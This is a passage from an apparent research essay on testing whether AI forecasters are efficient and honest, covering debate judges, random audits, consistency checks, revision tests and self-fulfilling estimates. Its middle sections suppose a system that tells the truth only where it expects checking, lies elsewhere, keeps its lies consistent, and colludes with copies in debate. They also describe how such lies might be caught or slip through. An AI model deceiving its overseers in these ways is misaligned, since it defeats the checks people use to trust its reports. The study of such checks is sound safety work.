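Suppose a system gives each of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 90% of them are right. After a debate, the judge objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she objects to 60 wrong ones and 135 right ones.

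| Judge's verdict | Answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 195 | 69% |
| Doesn't object | 805 | 95% |

The system isn't efficient relative to the judge with her debaters, even if she couldn't have predicted anything without them. But suppose the debaters are equally persuasive whether they are right or wrong, and she objects to 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the answers she accepts are right, as are 90% of those she objects to, so she has learned nothing from the 1,000 debates about which answers are right.

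We can learn which type of judge we have only by testing her on questions with known answers. We then have to assume that she does as well on questions without them, so debate still relies on extrapolation. Debate also can't confirm efficiency if both debaters share the system's blind spot, since neither will raise the point that matters. This is a real risk when the debaters are copies of the same model, or even different models whose errors are as closely correlated as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found.

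Recent evidence that assistance makes judges more accurate comes mainly from judges that are programs. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to review GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, together with the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% (see the table above). Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the correction came from reading GPT-5.1's reasons. GPT-5.1 therefore wasn't efficient relative to anyone who had the smaller model.

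He et al. also had copies of the same model debate each other. They used β₁ to measure how predictably opinions changed during the debates. It wasn't significantly different from zero in any of 18 combinations on forecasting questions, but it was significantly positive in 11 of 18 on paper acceptance. They didn't measure whether a human listener became more accurate.

People may gain less from debate than a trained program does. In the pooled results of 106 experiments, people working with an AI tended to do worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A human judge's record on test questions should therefore count for more than a general argument that debate favors the truth. Christiano considered debate as a way to match a system's knowledge, but thought none of the practical versions he listed would plausibly be enough without further ideas.

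### Accurate only where someone will check

So far we have assumed that the system reports its best estimates. Suppose instead that it does so only where it expects someone to check, and misleads us elsewhere. Its record on checked questions will be excellent, but we cannot use that record to judge its answers to unchecked ones.

A random sample can still catch lies if we draw it after the system has reported and the system can't guess which questions we will draw. Suppose we test 400 of 10,000 answers, and a single test is enough to expose a false one. If the system lies about 100 of them, we have a 98% chance of catching at least one lie. If it lies about only ten, the chance falls to 34%. Lies about probabilities are harder to expose. If the system says 2% when it believes 20%, the event usually won't happen either way, so we would notice only after testing many such lies. The system can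 also lie freely about any question it knows we could never test.

Consistency checks help by connecting untested answers to tested ones. Suppose a system believes that a reactor has a 20% chance of leaking but reports 2%. Engineers can test the valves, so it honestly reports a 30% chance that a valve will stick. To be consistent, it must put the chance of a leak after a valve sticks at no more than 2/30, or about 7%. If the engineers can test that too, the system must admit the risk, contradict itself, or give a false answer that they can catch. If they can't, it can stay consistent by giving a false answer to that question as well. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, assuming that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. A very capable system might have little difficulty keeping its lies consistent.

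Ordinary tests of revisions are easy to fool, because a system can revise a false estimate just as smoothly as an honest one. But we can turn them into a better test. We first collect the system's estimates, then announce that we will check a random half of the questions, and ask for all the estimates again. The announcement contains no information about reactors, so an honest system has no reason to change its estimates. If its estimates for the chosen half rise from 2% to 20%, we have caught it without waiting for any reactor to leak. (We must actually carry out the checks, or the system may learn to ignore the announcements.)

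Debate still works as a check if the opposing system knows what the first system knows and gains by revealing it. But two copies of a dishonest system might do better by supporting the same lie.

### Estimates that change the outcome

Some estimates affect the thing they describe. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if a trusted system reports at least a 50% chance that the bank will fail. The bank has a 90% chance of failing if they withdraw and a 10% chance if they don't. Reports of 90% and 10% would then both be accurate. Neither has a predictable error, so a system could be efficient relative to us with either report, but reporting 90% makes the bank much more likely to fail.

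Sometimes no accurate report exists, as with the paradoxical claims about a system's own probabilities. Suppose a town closes a mountain road whenever the reported chance of an accident is at least 50%. The chance is 60% if the road is open and zero if it is closed, so every report of 50% or more is too high and every report below 50% is too low. The town can make an accurate report possible by closing the road with a probability equal to the reported chance, q. The chance of an accident is then 0.6 × (1 − q), which equals q when q is 37.5%.

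Fluri and colleagues warn that their consistency checks aren't suited to such predictions, because the checks involve asking a system related questions in parallel. In the bank example, one copy of the system might give the bank a 90% chance of failing and another might give it a 90% chance of surviving. Each prediction would be accurate if published alone. Together they add up to 180% instead of 100%, although neither copy has misjudged how customers would react.

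When publishing an estimate can change the outcome, tests of revisions work only if the system takes its own future reports into account. If it says 10% today while planning to say 90% tomorrow, today's estimate is wrong because tomorrow's report will change the chance of failure. Extrapolation fails if we graded the system on unpublished estimates, because they didn't have the effects that published ones will. A human judge, with or without debaters, can ask for the chance of failure under each possible report and find that two reports would be accurate. She will then have to choose between them according to which outcome she wants.

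Random samples still show whether published estimates were accurate, but not whether publishing them caused what they predicted. We can test for that by keeping a random half of the estimates sealed. If 90% of the published predictions of bank failure come true and only 10% of the sealed ones do, publication is causing most of the failures. Running this test on banks would be reckless, but we could do it safely with forecasts of which songs will become hits.
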